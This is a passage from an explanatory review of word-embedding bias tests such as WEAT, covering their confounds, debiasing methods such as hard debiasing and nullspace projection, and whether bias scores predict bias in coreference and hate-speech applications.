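Every coefficient remained significant with the standard controls, which include poverty, education, population and region. But none was significant once van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often the Black names occurred relative to the White ones. Where few Black people live, few tweets mention the Black names, and the WEAT score goes up. The first column already gives a reason to doubt the score, since areas with higher WEAT scores had less racial resentment and less opposition to affirmative action. The name-frequency explanation is weakest for segregation, because its coefficient is the same size with the frequency control as with the standard ones.

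This study compares places, so it doesn't show how much of the 1.41 score that Caliskan and colleagues found for names in web text is due to word frequency. But some of their African American names were too rare in that text to use, so frequency probably raised their score too. Van Loon and colleagues advise anyone comparing places in this way to control for the frequency of the test words or to train vectors that are less sensitive to it.

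Names also carry information about age and class. The last of the ten WEATs uses first names to stand for young and old people. To measure bias against migrants in Spanish, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues took names from a study in which people had ranked them as upper or lower class, because class is closely related to being a migrant. If the lower-class names are closer to the unpleasant words, the tester cannot tell from the score whether the association is with migrants or with poor people. An English list of ethnic names has the same weakness unless the tester has matched the names for the typical age and class of the people who have them. Words like *african* and *european* avoid this problem, but people also use them about places, animals and languages.

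### Translated lists

WEAT lists do not work well when translated literally. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found several kinds of mistake in the existing Spanish version. The list of names still included *Amy*, which is rare among Spanish speakers and sounds upper-class. For *firearms*, the list had *arma de fuego*, which is correct but not the usual term for weapons. It is also three words long, so it has no vector in an ordinary embedding.

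Grammatical gender was a more serious problem. The Spanish nouns *ciencia* (science), *geometría* (geometry), *escultura* (sculpture) and *novela* (novel) are all feminine. Feminine nouns share articles and adjective endings with one another and with words such as *mujer* (woman), so their vectors are closer together. A test of whether words for science are nearer to words for men or for women will therefore partly measure Spanish grammar. In the literal translation, nearly all the nouns on both the science and the arts lists were feminine. WEAT subtracts one list's score from the other's, which would cancel the effect if grammar moved every noun by the same amount, but it may not. The team therefore considered the results misleading.

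The team rebuilt the lists around adjectives, which can take either gender. *Científico* and *científica* both mean *scientific*, so including both balances the genders. The team also balanced the pleasant and unpleasant words and combined the mathematics and science tests. The new test is fairer, but its words no longer match those in the English test, so a difference between Spanish and English scores may come from the lists. The comparison of 82 language editions of Wikipedia used translated lists and faces both problems.

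### Analogies that cannot return the same word

The most famous result in this field, *man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker*, is also one of the least reliable. Researchers exclude the three words in the question from the usual analogy search because it would otherwise often return one of them. The search therefore cannot return *computer programmer* as the answer for *woman*, whichever embedding is used.

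A calculation shows how much the rule matters. In the Google News vectors, *man* and *woman* have a cosine of 0.77, so with vectors of length 1, *woman* minus *man* has a length of only 0.68. If this difference is at a right angle to *computer programmer*, adding it to *computer programmer* gives a point whose cosine with *computer programmer* is still 0.83. *Homemaker* has a cosine of 0.50 with *computer programmer*. To be nearer to that point than *computer programmer* is, it would need a cosine of at least 0.74 with the difference, which few words could have.

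According to Zhang and colleagues, Malvina Nissim, Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot argued that the ban on input words makes embeddings look more biased than they are. Without the ban, the search produces the answer in the title of their paper, "Man is to doctor as woman is to doctor".

Zhang and colleagues argue that the *homemaker* analogy isn't evidence of gender bias. If two words in an analogy question are very similar, as *man* and *woman* are, the answer will be a word similar to the remaining word, whatever the relation between those two. For example, the vectors complete *man is to apple as woman is to* with *apples*, though the difference between *apple* and *apples* has nothing to do with gender. The team put 550 word pairs unrelated to gender, such as singulars and plurals, into the same question. Given the first word of a pair, the vectors answered with the second in 22% of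 all the pairs and 76% of the singular-plural pairs.

This explains why the answer is a word near *computer programmer*. It does not fully explain why the search returned *homemaker* rather than another nearby word. Zhang and colleagues attribute that to noise, but *homemaker* was the occupation furthest towards *she* in the ranking by Bolukbasi and colleagues, so gender very likely influenced the result. The analogy is reasonable evidence that *homemaker* leans female, though poor evidence of whether *computer programmer* leans male or female.

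The program that Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote to generate analogies has a related flaw. It accepts only pairs of words with a cosine of at least 0.5, and the two words must differ, so it can never pair *doctor* with *doctor*. The list therefore has no unbiased answers to count and compare with the stereotyped ones.

### Training again

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text produce different vectors, but this is one of the smaller problems. Du and colleagues trained 32 embeddings with different random seeds for each combination of two algorithms and three collections of text. They measured how consistent each word's gender scores were across runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most words scored above 0.6, which counts as at least moderate reliability.

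Rare words had lower reliability. In skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia articles, about one in 1,000 words in the full vocabulary had a reliability below 0.5, compared with one in 10,000 among common words. Singular pairs, such as *boy* and *girl*, were more consistent than the same pairs in the plural.

Small differences between embeddings can still be due to the seed. In the experiment of Brunet and colleagues, d varied so much between runs that a gap of 0.1 between two newspapers would mean little. Ready-made embeddings have the same uncertainty, but users can't see it because the file they download is the result of a single run. For its RIPA scores, *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* trained ten embeddings with each method and gave the lowest, middle and highest score.

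### Crowded vectors

Cosines are easiest to interpret when vectors spread evenly in all directions, so that two random words have a cosine near zero. Real embeddings are anisotropic, meaning that their vectors crowd toward some directions. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured an average cosine of 0.059 between random words in the Google News vectors and 0.192 in a set of GloVe vectors. WEAT subtracts cosines from one another, so crowding would cancel out if it raised every cosine equally. It distorts the score when some word lists lie further along the crowded directions than others.

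Their remedy is to "whiten" the vectors before the test:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. The formula centres the vectors at zero, then shrinks directions with high variation and stretches those with low variation. Several transformations even out the variation, and the team chose the one that moves the vectors least.

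Ono and colleagues ran the ten standard WEATs on seven models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in the tests of European American and African American names. For the two static embeddings, GloVe and word2vec, 4 of 20 results lost significance and none gained it. In GloVe, the effect size d for the first of the three name tests fell from 0.95 to 0.24. The career and family result fell only slightly, from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe and from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec.

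A lower score after whitening does not prove that the original score was wrong. Whitening improved the match between GloVe's cosines and human ratings of word similarity, from 0.477 to 0.586 on one benchmark, but slightly worsened it for word2vec, from 0.686 to 0.661. In word2vec, it also cut the score for instruments and weapons from 1.63 to 1.03, though almost everyone accepts that people find instruments more pleasant than weapons. Whitening evidently removes some real association along with the distortion.

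Ono and colleagues don't know why the results of the name tests weakened most. Word frequency may be the reason. Valentini and colleagues found that the two directions with the most variation in skip-gram vectors closely track how common words are, and whitening shrinks those directions. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The career and family result is much more robust than the result for ethnic names, which also varied far more with vector size in Rai and Awekar's word2vec experiment.

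### What a careful test reports

*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) points out that there is no standard for what evidence a bias measure needs before people rely on it. Still, the studies above suggest what a tester should publish alongside d.

A tester who reports a high score should first give the word lists, the reasons for choosing them, and results for more than one reasonable version of each list. Resampling the words gives an interval that shows how much the score depends on which words were chosen. This interval doesn't cover variation between training runs, so a tester who trains the vectors should repeat the training several times and report the range of scores.

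The tester should also state how often each test word occurs in the text. If the words in one list are much rarer than those in the other, a second test with lists of similar frequency will show whether the score persists. A stricter check is to shuffle the words in the text, retrain the vectors and repeat the test, since any score that remains cannot come from the text's meaning.

Finally, the tester needs baselines for the score. A test on flowers and insects shows whether the embedding captures an association that everyone agrees on. For a baseline where no association is expected, the tester can draw many random lists of neutral words, as common as the real ones, and calculate d and the raw associations for each. Friedman and colleagues used random lists in a similar way when they compared countries.

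Someone who has only a downloaded embedding can't shuffle the training text or retrain the embedding, and may have a frequency ranking instead of exact word counts. But alternative word lists, resampling and random baselines need only the vectors, and a laptop can run them all in minutes.

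## Does a low score mean the bias is gone?

A score near zero is weak evidence that an embedding is free of bias. The test covers only a few words, and opposite leanings can cancel out in its averages. The best-known method for removing gender from word vectors also lowers the scores far more than it reduces the gender information in the vectors.

### What the scores leave out

A WEAT score depends only on the vectors of the words in the test's lists. The science and arts test that Brunet and colleagues used has 32 words, while the Google News embedding has three million entries. An embedding with a low score on that test could still contain strong stereotypes about nurses, immigrants or anyone else outside the lists. Even for the listed words, a fall in the score can come mostly from the rarest ones, whose vectors moved most when Brunet and colleagues deleted articles.

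Averages can hide a bias in the listed words too. Suppose a tester compares hospital jobs (*surgeon* and *nurse*) with school jobs (*principal* and *librarian*), and their associations with male words are 0.10, −0.10, 0.10 and −0.10. Each list averages zero, so d is zero, although all four words clearly lean male or female. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* proves that this can happen and argues that a list should count as unbiased only if every word in it is. If all the words lean equally far the same way, the formula for d divides zero by zero and gives no score. *The SAME score* (2022) makes the same point with *secretary* and *engineer*, which produce a WEAT score of zero whenever they lean equally towards *he* or *she*.

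Direct bias uses absolute values, so opposite leanings can't cancel, but it can miss a bias if the gender direction is wrong. For example, in a two-dimensional space, one pair might have its female word at (1, 2) and its male word at (−1, −2), and another might have them at (1, −2) and (−1, 2). A word at (1, 0) is closer to the female word in both pairs. But the vectors vary most along the vertical axis, so principal component analysis gives that axis as the gender direction, and the word's direct bias is zero. *Semantic Properties* found a milder version of this problem in the contextual model BERT, where two unusual pairs out of 25 largely determined the direction.

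### How hard debiasing works

Bolukbasi and colleagues designed hard debiasing to remove direct bias completely. It has three steps:

1. **Find the gender direction.** This is the direction g, calculated from ten pairs such as *she* and *he*.
2. **Neutralise.** For each word that ought to be neutral, subtract the part of its vector that lies along g, then rescale the vector to length 1.
3. **Equalise.** Adjust pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that they differ only along g and are equally far from zero on either side.

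In symbols, step 2 replaces a neutral word's vector w with

(w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

Neutralising alone is not enough, because the two words in a pair can differ in ways other than gender. Suppose the first coordinate is gender and the second is everything else, with *grandmother* at (0.28, 0.96), *grandfather* at (−0.60, 0.80) and the neutralised word *babysit* at (0, 1). The cosine of *babysit* is 0.96 with *grandmother* and 0.80 with *grandfather*. Equalising gives both words in the pair the average of their second coordinates, 0.88, and sets their first coordinates to 0.475 and −0.475 so that each vector has length 1. *Babysit* then has a cosine of 0.88 with both.

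Somebody also has to decide which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to help choose 218 gender-specific words by hand, then trained a classifier to find similar ones. The classifier brought the total to 6,449, and they treated the rest of the three million entries as neutral.

After these steps, a WEAT that uses the equalised pairs as its attribute words will show no association for any neutral word, whatever the training text contained. Standard benchmark scores barely change.

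Indirect bias also seemed to fall. *Infielder* and *major leaguer* replaced *receptionist* and *waitress* among the five occupations at the softball end of the line from *football* to *softball*. Bolukbasi and colleagues considered this promising, but had no independent measure of how much indirect bias there was to remove.

### What stays behind

Removing one direction from word vectors leaves the other similarities between stereotypically female words. In vectors with three coordinates, for example, the first might be the gender direction, the second a trait that many of these words share, perhaps from appearing in articles about care and the home, and the third something unrelated to gender.

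| Word | Before neutralising | After neutralising (before rescaling) |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.30, 0.80, 0.52) | (0, 0.80, 0.52) |
| receptionist | (0.30, 0.80, −0.52) | (0, 0.80, −0.52) |
| engineer | (−0.30, −0.80, 0.52) | (0, −0.80, 0.52) |

After neutralising, *nurse*, *receptionist* and *engineer* all score exactly zero on the gender direction. But the cosine between *nurse* and *receptionist* falls only from 0.46 to 0.41, and the cosine between *nurse* and *engineer* rises only from −0.46 to −0.41. The sign of the second coordinate still separates the two female-leaning words from the male-leaning one.

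Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether this happens in two real embeddings. The first was the Google News embedding after hard debiasing, which they compared with the original Google News vectors. The second was GN-GloVe, which Jieyu Zhao and others had trained in 2018 with a modified version of GloVe. Its training pushes gender information into the last coordinate of each vector, which users can then drop, and keeps the rest of each neutral word's vector at a right angle to the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg compared GN-GloVe with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text.

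They left out words that are gendered by definition, such as *mother*, and labelled the rest male or female by their position along the line from *he* to *she* in the original vectors. They then tested whether those labels could still be recovered from the debiased vectors.

In the first experiment, they took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort them into two clusters without using the labels. In the second, they took the 5,000 most biased words, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and used it to predict the labels of the other 4,000. They used a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which allows curved boundaries between the classes. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours were originally male-biased and correlated this count with the word's original bias.

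| Measure | Google News | Hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with male neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with male neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time in the first two rows, so most of the gender information was still there. *Nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*.

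Gonen and Goldberg also ran three WEATs, on career and family, mathematics and arts, and science and arts. They represented the genders by first names such as Amy and John, because the debiasing methods deal well with words like *girl* and *her*. All three associations were statistically significant in both debiased embeddings, although the science and arts result was only just significant in the hard-debiased one (p = 0.047). A WEAT with names can therefore detect bias in vectors that pass a WEAT with pronouns.

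Later studies found much the same. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) applied hard debiasing to several Dutch embeddings. In four of them, the clusters matched the gender labels almost perfectly before and after debiasing. In a fastText embedding, the match was already poor (61%) and hardly changed. In *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020), GloVe vectors showed no significant bias on two of three WEATs, but a classifier could still easily separate male words from female words. In the clustering tests of *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024), most debiasing methods did no better than the original embeddings. Masking stereotypically male and female names helped slightly more than removing gendered words, which suggests that names carry much of the remaining information.

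Some of this information may not be bias. Gonen and Goldberg's most male words included *rookie*, *training camp* and *knee surgery*, and their most female words included *breastfeeding*, *sew* and *watercolors*. Sports words would cluster together in any useful embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues said they wanted to keep the similarities among words about football or fashion, so perfectly mixed clusters would have meant that their method had removed those similarities too. The experiments also used the most strongly gendered words, and weaker associations may be harder to recover.

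Gonen and Goldberg argue that a program can discriminate without using the gender direction. A résumé filter trained on past decisions could learn to prefer words that men use more often, and debiased vectors would still group those words together. Their results show that this information is available to such a filter, but not how often filters use it.

### Removing everything a linear classifier can find

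Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, responded with a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection. Instead of choosing a gender direction in advance, it trains a linear classifier to predict whether a word is male or female. Such a classifier adds up the coordinates of a vector with learned weights, so it uses only one direction, u. The method removes that direction from every vector:

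x′ = x − (u · x) u, with u scaled to length 1

The classifier's weighted sum is now zero for every word, so it can't tell the words apart. But other directions also carry some gender information, so the method trains a new classifier on the altered vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until new classifiers do no better than guessing.

The team ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, using 7,500 male, 7,500 female and 7,500 neutral words. The learned directions worked much better than hand-picked ones. After the removal of ten learned directions, a linear classifier's accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after the removal of the ten directions given by pairs such as *she* and *he*. The full procedure passed most of the tests that earlier methods had failed:

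| Test | Before | After 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 49.3% |
| Overlap of clusters with gender | 100% | 0.31% |
| Correlation with the gender of neighbours, professions | 0.852 | 0.734 |

The three WEATs with first names were no longer significant (p-values of 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761), but a small neural network could still recover a word's gender label 85.0% of the time. An RBF support vector machine, the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance. A tester who had tried only that classifier, or only the WEATs, would have concluded that the gender information was gone.

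Removing linear information is still useful. Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to an occupation classifier like those in *Bias in Bios*, using fastText vectors. Their summary measure of the gap between men's and women's recognition rates fell from 0.184 to 0.089, and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 73.0%. The method suits this kind of classifier because the classifier's final step is linear.

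Later methods protect against linear classifiers more efficiently. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection protects about as well as 35 rounds and disturbs the other words less. But the 35 rounds gave better WEAT scores, so embeddings with similar protection can have different scores. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula that removes the correlation between the vectors and the label while changing the vectors as little as possible. With two groups, both end up with the same average vector.

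Two groups of word vectors can have the same average and still differ in other ways. Suppose the male words are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the female words are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and a logistic regression trained on these four points learns nothing, because its best weights are all zero. But multiplying a word's two coordinates gives 1 for every male word and −1 for every female word, and a neural network can learn that rule. The linear guarantee is also limited, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, because some linear scores can still rank members of one group above the other when the averages are equal.

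A guarantee for a whole data set may not hold within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender might be unrecoverable from a collection of biographies as a whole but recoverable from the nurses' biographies. In their biography experiment, they therefore trained each classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen occupation.

Researchers have also tried to remove nonlinear information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifiers of nullspace projection with neural networks, but *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still describes the general problem as largely unsolved. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that suitable classifiers could still partly recover gender after earlier nonlinear methods had been applied. Their own method protects better against such recovery,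 and they track how much task performance falls as it removes more information.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that complete removal is possible under ideal conditions. One program turns each vector into a new one that should contain no information about gender. A second program rebuilds the original from the new vector and the gender label. If the rebuilding is perfect and the new vector is statistically independent of gender, the new vector retains everything except gender. The proof assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping, which Simai and colleagues call idealised. In ordinary text, gender is correlated with sport, fashion and occupation, so a method has to give up some useful information or leave some gender information in. Training also may not achieve perfect rebuilding and independence from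 gender.

### Tests too weak to find anything

A test can also return a low score because it has too little data. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, worked out when this happens for linear probes, which are classifiers that researchers train to detect a group from a model's internal vectors. Their theory concerns sentences in language models, and many of those sentences don't mention a group.

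They assume that a share α of the texts contains an explicit marker, such as *man* or *woman*. The vectors of marked texts form two bell-shaped clusters, one for each group, with the same spread and a distance s between their centres, measured in units of that spread. The vectors of unmarked texts form a third cluster halfway between the two and carry no information about the group. The probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, where 0.5 is chance. Under these assumptions, the best possible AUC is

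α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The three terms cover pairs in which both texts, one text or neither text has a marker. If the clusters are far apart, both values of Φ are close to 1. With markers in 30% of the texts, the best possible AUC is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755, even though the model separates the marked texts perfectly. With markers in 5% of the texts, it is 0.549. In a sample of 300 texts, chance produces an AUC above about 0.555 5% of the time, so a probe would often miss the signal. Hai and Li recommend calling such a result "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

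The theory fitted six language models fairly well for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence had a marker, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When 30% of 300 sentences had markers, it was between 0.67 and 0.73. Under the theory's assumptions, a nonlinear probe can't do better, because the unmarked sentences don't contain the missing information. After nullspace projection, by contrast, the information is still in the vectors, but a linear classifier can't use it. The theory also covers vectors that lie on a curved surface. A linear probe can then use only the straight-line distance between two groups, which has a limit however far apart the groups are along the surface.

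The weakest assumption is that unmarked texts are neutral, since sentences about occupations often weren't. A probe trained only on explicit gender markers could partly distinguish stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones in unmarked sentences, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87. Hai and Li avoided this problem by giving unmarked sentences random labels, but the formula can fail in natural text, where group and stereotype go together.

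A WEAT with short word lists can miss a real bias. Suppose the target words are random samples from two large sets of words with a true effect size of 0.5. By a standard power calculation, a test with eight words in each list would give a significant result only about one time in four. To find the effect four times in five, the tester would need nearly 50 words in each list.

### Why high and low scores are not equally informative

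One sound example is enough to show that an embedding associates science with men, but a tester would have to rule out every association, for every choice of words and every kind of classifier, to show that it has no gender bias. The vectors from nullspace projection passed three WEATs, a clustering test and a test with a linear classifier, but a small neural network could still predict their gender labels.

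A high d can be a false alarm caused by very short word lists, grammatical gender or rare names. On its own, it doesn't show that the training text contains a stereotype, or even that the vectors contain a sizable association.

In other false alarms, the association is real but a stereotype didn't cause it. In vectors trained on shuffled Wikipedia text, common words are closer to *he*, even though the text has no meaning. An application built on those vectors would still inherit the association. A high score is good evidence of an association in the vectors if the raw differences are large and the result holds for other reasonable word lists. It is good evidence of a stereotype in the text only if the tester has also ruled out word frequency and grammar as causes.

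The same distortions can make a score too low. A difference in word frequency can cancel out a real stereotype, just as it can create a false one. The tester can make a low score more informative by using long word lists, trying names as well as pronouns, and checking that the embedding passes the test on flowers and insects. If the score stays low, the tester can put an upper limit on the association between the tested words. That limit may be useful for a product that uses only a fixed list of job titles, but it doesn't show that the rest of the embedding is unbiased.

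## Do the scores predict biased behaviour in applications?

The scores can predict bias in coreference resolution under favourable conditions, but there is little evidence that they do so in other applications. Two teams have trained applications on many versions of the same static embeddings and compared WEAT scores with the applications' bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation that held across tasks and advised against using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. Katô and Miyao repeated the experiment with test words taken from the applications' data. They found correlations of up to 0.91 for coreference resolution, but only weak ones for hate speech detection.

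### Making embeddings more and less biased

To calculate a correlation, researchers need many embeddings with different amounts of bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made them by altering ordinary word2vec and fastText vectors, reducing the bias in some and increasing it in others. Hard debiasing barely changes which words are neighbours, so they expected it to lower the WEAT score without affecting the application. They used two other methods instead.

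Dataset balancing changes the text before training. A program looks for sentences that match a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", and sentences that go against it, such as "He was a talented housekeeper". Deleting some stereotypical sentences reduces the bias, and deleting some anti-stereotypical ones increases it. The deletions never exceeded 5% of the text.

Attract-Repel changes the vectors after training. Nikola Mrkšić and others designed it in 2017 to improve embeddings with the help of a dictionary, by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. For two words l and r that should be close, the program tries to minimise a cost:

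max(0, δ + cos(l, t) − cos(l, r))

Here t is the nearest other word to l in the batch of words the program is working on. The loss is zero when l is closer to r than to t by at least δ. A similar loss pushes antonyms apart, and a third keeps each vector near its original position so that the word keeps the rest of its meaning. To reduce gender bias, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues treated pairs like *she* and *analyst* as synonyms and pairs like *she* and *housekeeper* as antonyms. To increase it, they swapped the synonyms and antonyms.

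Both methods need lists of words. The team took the words from the three WEATs about gender (career and family, maths and arts, science and arts) and added the 100 nearest neighbours of each. After removing duplicates and odd entries, they had between 200 and 400 words.

They then trained an application on each altered embedding, keeping the vectors fixed, and measured the gap in precision or recall between groups. For coreference resolution they used WinoBias, which compares stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences about occupations. For hate speech they trained a classifier to detect hateful tweets, then compared its results on tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women. Low precision for one group means the classifier flags many harmless tweets aimed at that group, and low recall means it misses many hateful ones. They also tested hate speech detection in Spanish for bias about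 gender and migrants.

### Results by task

There were 32 comparisons, covering three WEATs for each English task and one for each Spanish bias, each measured with two embedding algorithms and two kinds of gap. If WEAT were a good general predictor, all of them would show a clear positive correlation.

Coreference resolution came closest to showing that the scores predict bias. With word2vec, higher WEAT scores correlated moderately and significantly with larger gaps in both precision and recall. With fastText, there was no significant correlation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think this may be because fastText builds vectors from parts of words. The vector for *childish* shares pieces with *child* and with many unrelated words, so a change to the training text can unintentionally affect other words.

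For English hate speech, there was no correlation overall, but this hid two opposite trends in recall. Higher WEAT scores went with larger recall gaps among embeddings altered with Attract-Repel, but with smaller gaps among those altered by dataset balancing. An engineer therefore could not tell from a lower WEAT score whether to expect a fairer detector without knowing how the score had been lowered.

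In Spanish, the team found no positive correlation for gender under any condition, and a moderate negative one for precision with fastText. The results for migrants were mixed, and the team suspects that the few apparent trends are noise. The Spanish results are weaker evidence because the team had only one set of rebuilt word lists for each bias, the methods altered Spanish vectors less evenly, and the migrant test relied on first names, which are rare on Twitter.

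The detectors trained on unaltered vectors also differed. With fastText vectors, precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, but with word2vec vectors trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points lower. Recall was 6 points lower for tweets aimed at men with both algorithms. The choice of embedding algorithm therefore reversed the bias in precision, which a test of the training text could not have predicted because the text was identical.

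### Matching the words to the application

Katô and Miyao suspected that the correlations were low because the two kinds of score measured different biases. WEAT 7 compares maths and arts words, while WinoBias is about occupations such as physician and secretary. Hardly any of the career words in WEAT 6 name an occupation; the list consists of words like *salary*, *corporation* and *office*. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had nevertheless considered WinoBias a close match for WEAT because both use career words.

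For coreference resolution, Katô and Miyao therefore used the occupations in WinoBias as target words, divided into stereotypically male and female ones. The two sets of attribute words were *he* and *him*, and *she* and *her*.

Hate speech has no ready-made list, so they looked for words that are unusually common in hateful tweets, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(hateful, w) = log₂( P(w | hateful) / P(w) )

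A word that is four times as common in hateful tweets as in tweets overall has a score of 2. Katô and Miyao took the 40 highest-scoring words, leaving out those that appeared in fewer than ten tweets, and chose the final list from them by hand. They found words for harmless tweets and for each group in the same way. They tested for gender bias and also whether the detector treats tweets in African American English differently from tweets that sound white, using a program that estimates a tweet's dialect.

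They also produced more embeddings than Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. For dataset balancing, they kept stereotypical sentences with ten different probabilities, from 0 to 0.9, and did the same for anti-stereotypical sentences, which gave 20 embeddings. Twelve settings of Attract-Repel, each run in both directions, gave another 24. Including the unaltered vectors, they had 45 embeddings for each combination of algorithm and word lists. The table shows the rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1. Resolving the pronoun in WinoBias type 1 sentences requires knowledge of the world, while grammar is enough for type 2.

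| Application | Algorithm | Matched lists | Standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias type 1 | word2vec | 0.83 to 0.84 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| WinoBias type 1 | fastText | 0.91 | −0.12 to −0.08 |
| WinoBias type 2 | word2vec | 0.90 to 0.91 | −0.16 to −0.09 |
| WinoBias type 2 | fastText | 0.88 to 0.89 | −0.22 to −0.17 |
| Hate speech, gender | word2vec | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Hate speech, gender | fastText | −0.14 to 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
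| Hate speech, race | word2vec | −0.20 to 0.24 | −0.07 to 0.06 |
| Hate speech, race | fastText | −0.23 to 0.09 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For coreference resolution, the matched lists gave strong correlations for both embedding algorithms, including fastText, for which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found none. RNSB, the metric that uses a small classifier, had weaker correlations than WEAT, between 0.56 and 0.67. Embeddings with similar RNSB scores had very different gaps on WinoBias, so Katô and Miyao consider RNSB too unreliable for estimating the gap.

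Neither team found a strong relationship for hate speech, so they agree more on this than their conclusions suggest. For coreference resolution, with the standard lists and word2vec, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a moderate correlation, while Katô and Miyao found almost none. Matching can't explain this difference. One possible reason is that Katô and Miyao added only 10 neighbours per word when they altered the vectors, to keep out unsuitable words. The earlier team added 100, so it may have altered more of the occupations that WinoBias tests. The corpora also differed, with about 440 million words of Wikipedia text in the earlier study and 3.1 billion in the later one.

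Studies of contextual models disagree too, and *Bias after Prompting* (2025) lists mismatched metrics among the possible reasons.

### What a correlation of 0.9 shows

The table's two columns come from different embeddings, so differences between them can't be attributed to the scoring lists alone. For the matched column, Katô and Miyao expanded the WinoBias lists, used the expanded lists to alter the vectors, and then scored the vectors on the WinoBias lists. For the other column, they used expanded WEAT lists to alter the vectors and the original WEAT lists to score them.

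The high correlation is therefore partly built into the design, because the same intervention changes both scores. Suppose Attract-Repel treats *secretary* and *he* as synonyms and moves their vectors closer together. The WEAT score falls because it is calculated from the cosine between those vectors. The coreference system takes the same vectors as input, so it becomes more likely to link *he* to the secretary.

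This finding is still useful because it shows that the positions of occupation words relative to pronouns affect how the system resolves pronouns, and that larger changes tend to have larger effects. In the standard column, altering words such as *algebra* and *poetry* has no consistent effect on how the system treats secretaries. That is reasonable behaviour for an application, and it doesn't mean that WEAT failed to measure the bias about algebra.

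An engineer usually wants to know which of two embeddings, trained by other people on different text, will produce the more biased application, and whether the WEAT score predicts this. Such embeddings differ in vocabulary, quality and many associations besides those on the list, any of which could affect the application. The 45 embeddings, by contrast, came from the same text and algorithm, and differed mainly in the words that WEAT then measured.

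Neither team checked whether the scores still follow the gaps when the WinoBias lists are applied to embeddings altered with the maths and arts lists, or to unaltered embeddings.

The altered embeddings also cover an unusually wide range of bias, from heavily debiased to heavily exaggerated, and a wide range makes a correlation look stronger. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, then reducing the spread of the scores to a fraction k of its original size changes a correlation r to

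r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

If the scores of ordinary embeddings were only a fifth as spread out as those of the altered ones (an invented figure), a correlation of 0.9 would fall to 0.38, which is too weak a basis for choosing between two embeddings with any confidence.

A correlation also doesn't show how large the gap is when the score is zero, because adding 0.1 to every gap would leave the correlation the same. Katô and Miyao found that the F1 gap on WinoBias was still about 0.1 when WEAT was zero. Some of this remaining gap probably comes from the coreference system's training data, in which most of the people are men. Removing it by changing the vectors alone would mean pushing WEAT below zero, so that the vectors had the opposite stereotype. For this reason, Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT as a substitute for WinoBias, even though their study has the strongest evidence for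 doing so.

### Why coreference resolution suits the test

In a WinoBias sentence, the system must link a pronoun to one of two occupations. When WEAT's word lists match the WinoBias words, it measures how close the vectors of those occupations are to the vectors of those pronouns. The application and the test therefore depend on nearly the same comparison. WinoBias sentences are short and designed to give few other clues, especially in type 1.

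A hate speech detector has to classify a whole tweet. Katô and Miyao point out that a hateful word doesn't make a tweet hate speech, since people also use such words jokingly or to report what somebody else said. WEAT measures words without their sentences, so it can't distinguish these uses. The detector also learns from 76,496 labelled tweets which words and phrases tend to signal hatred. It may learn this well enough that small differences in the original vectors hardly matter, although the experiment didn't test this.

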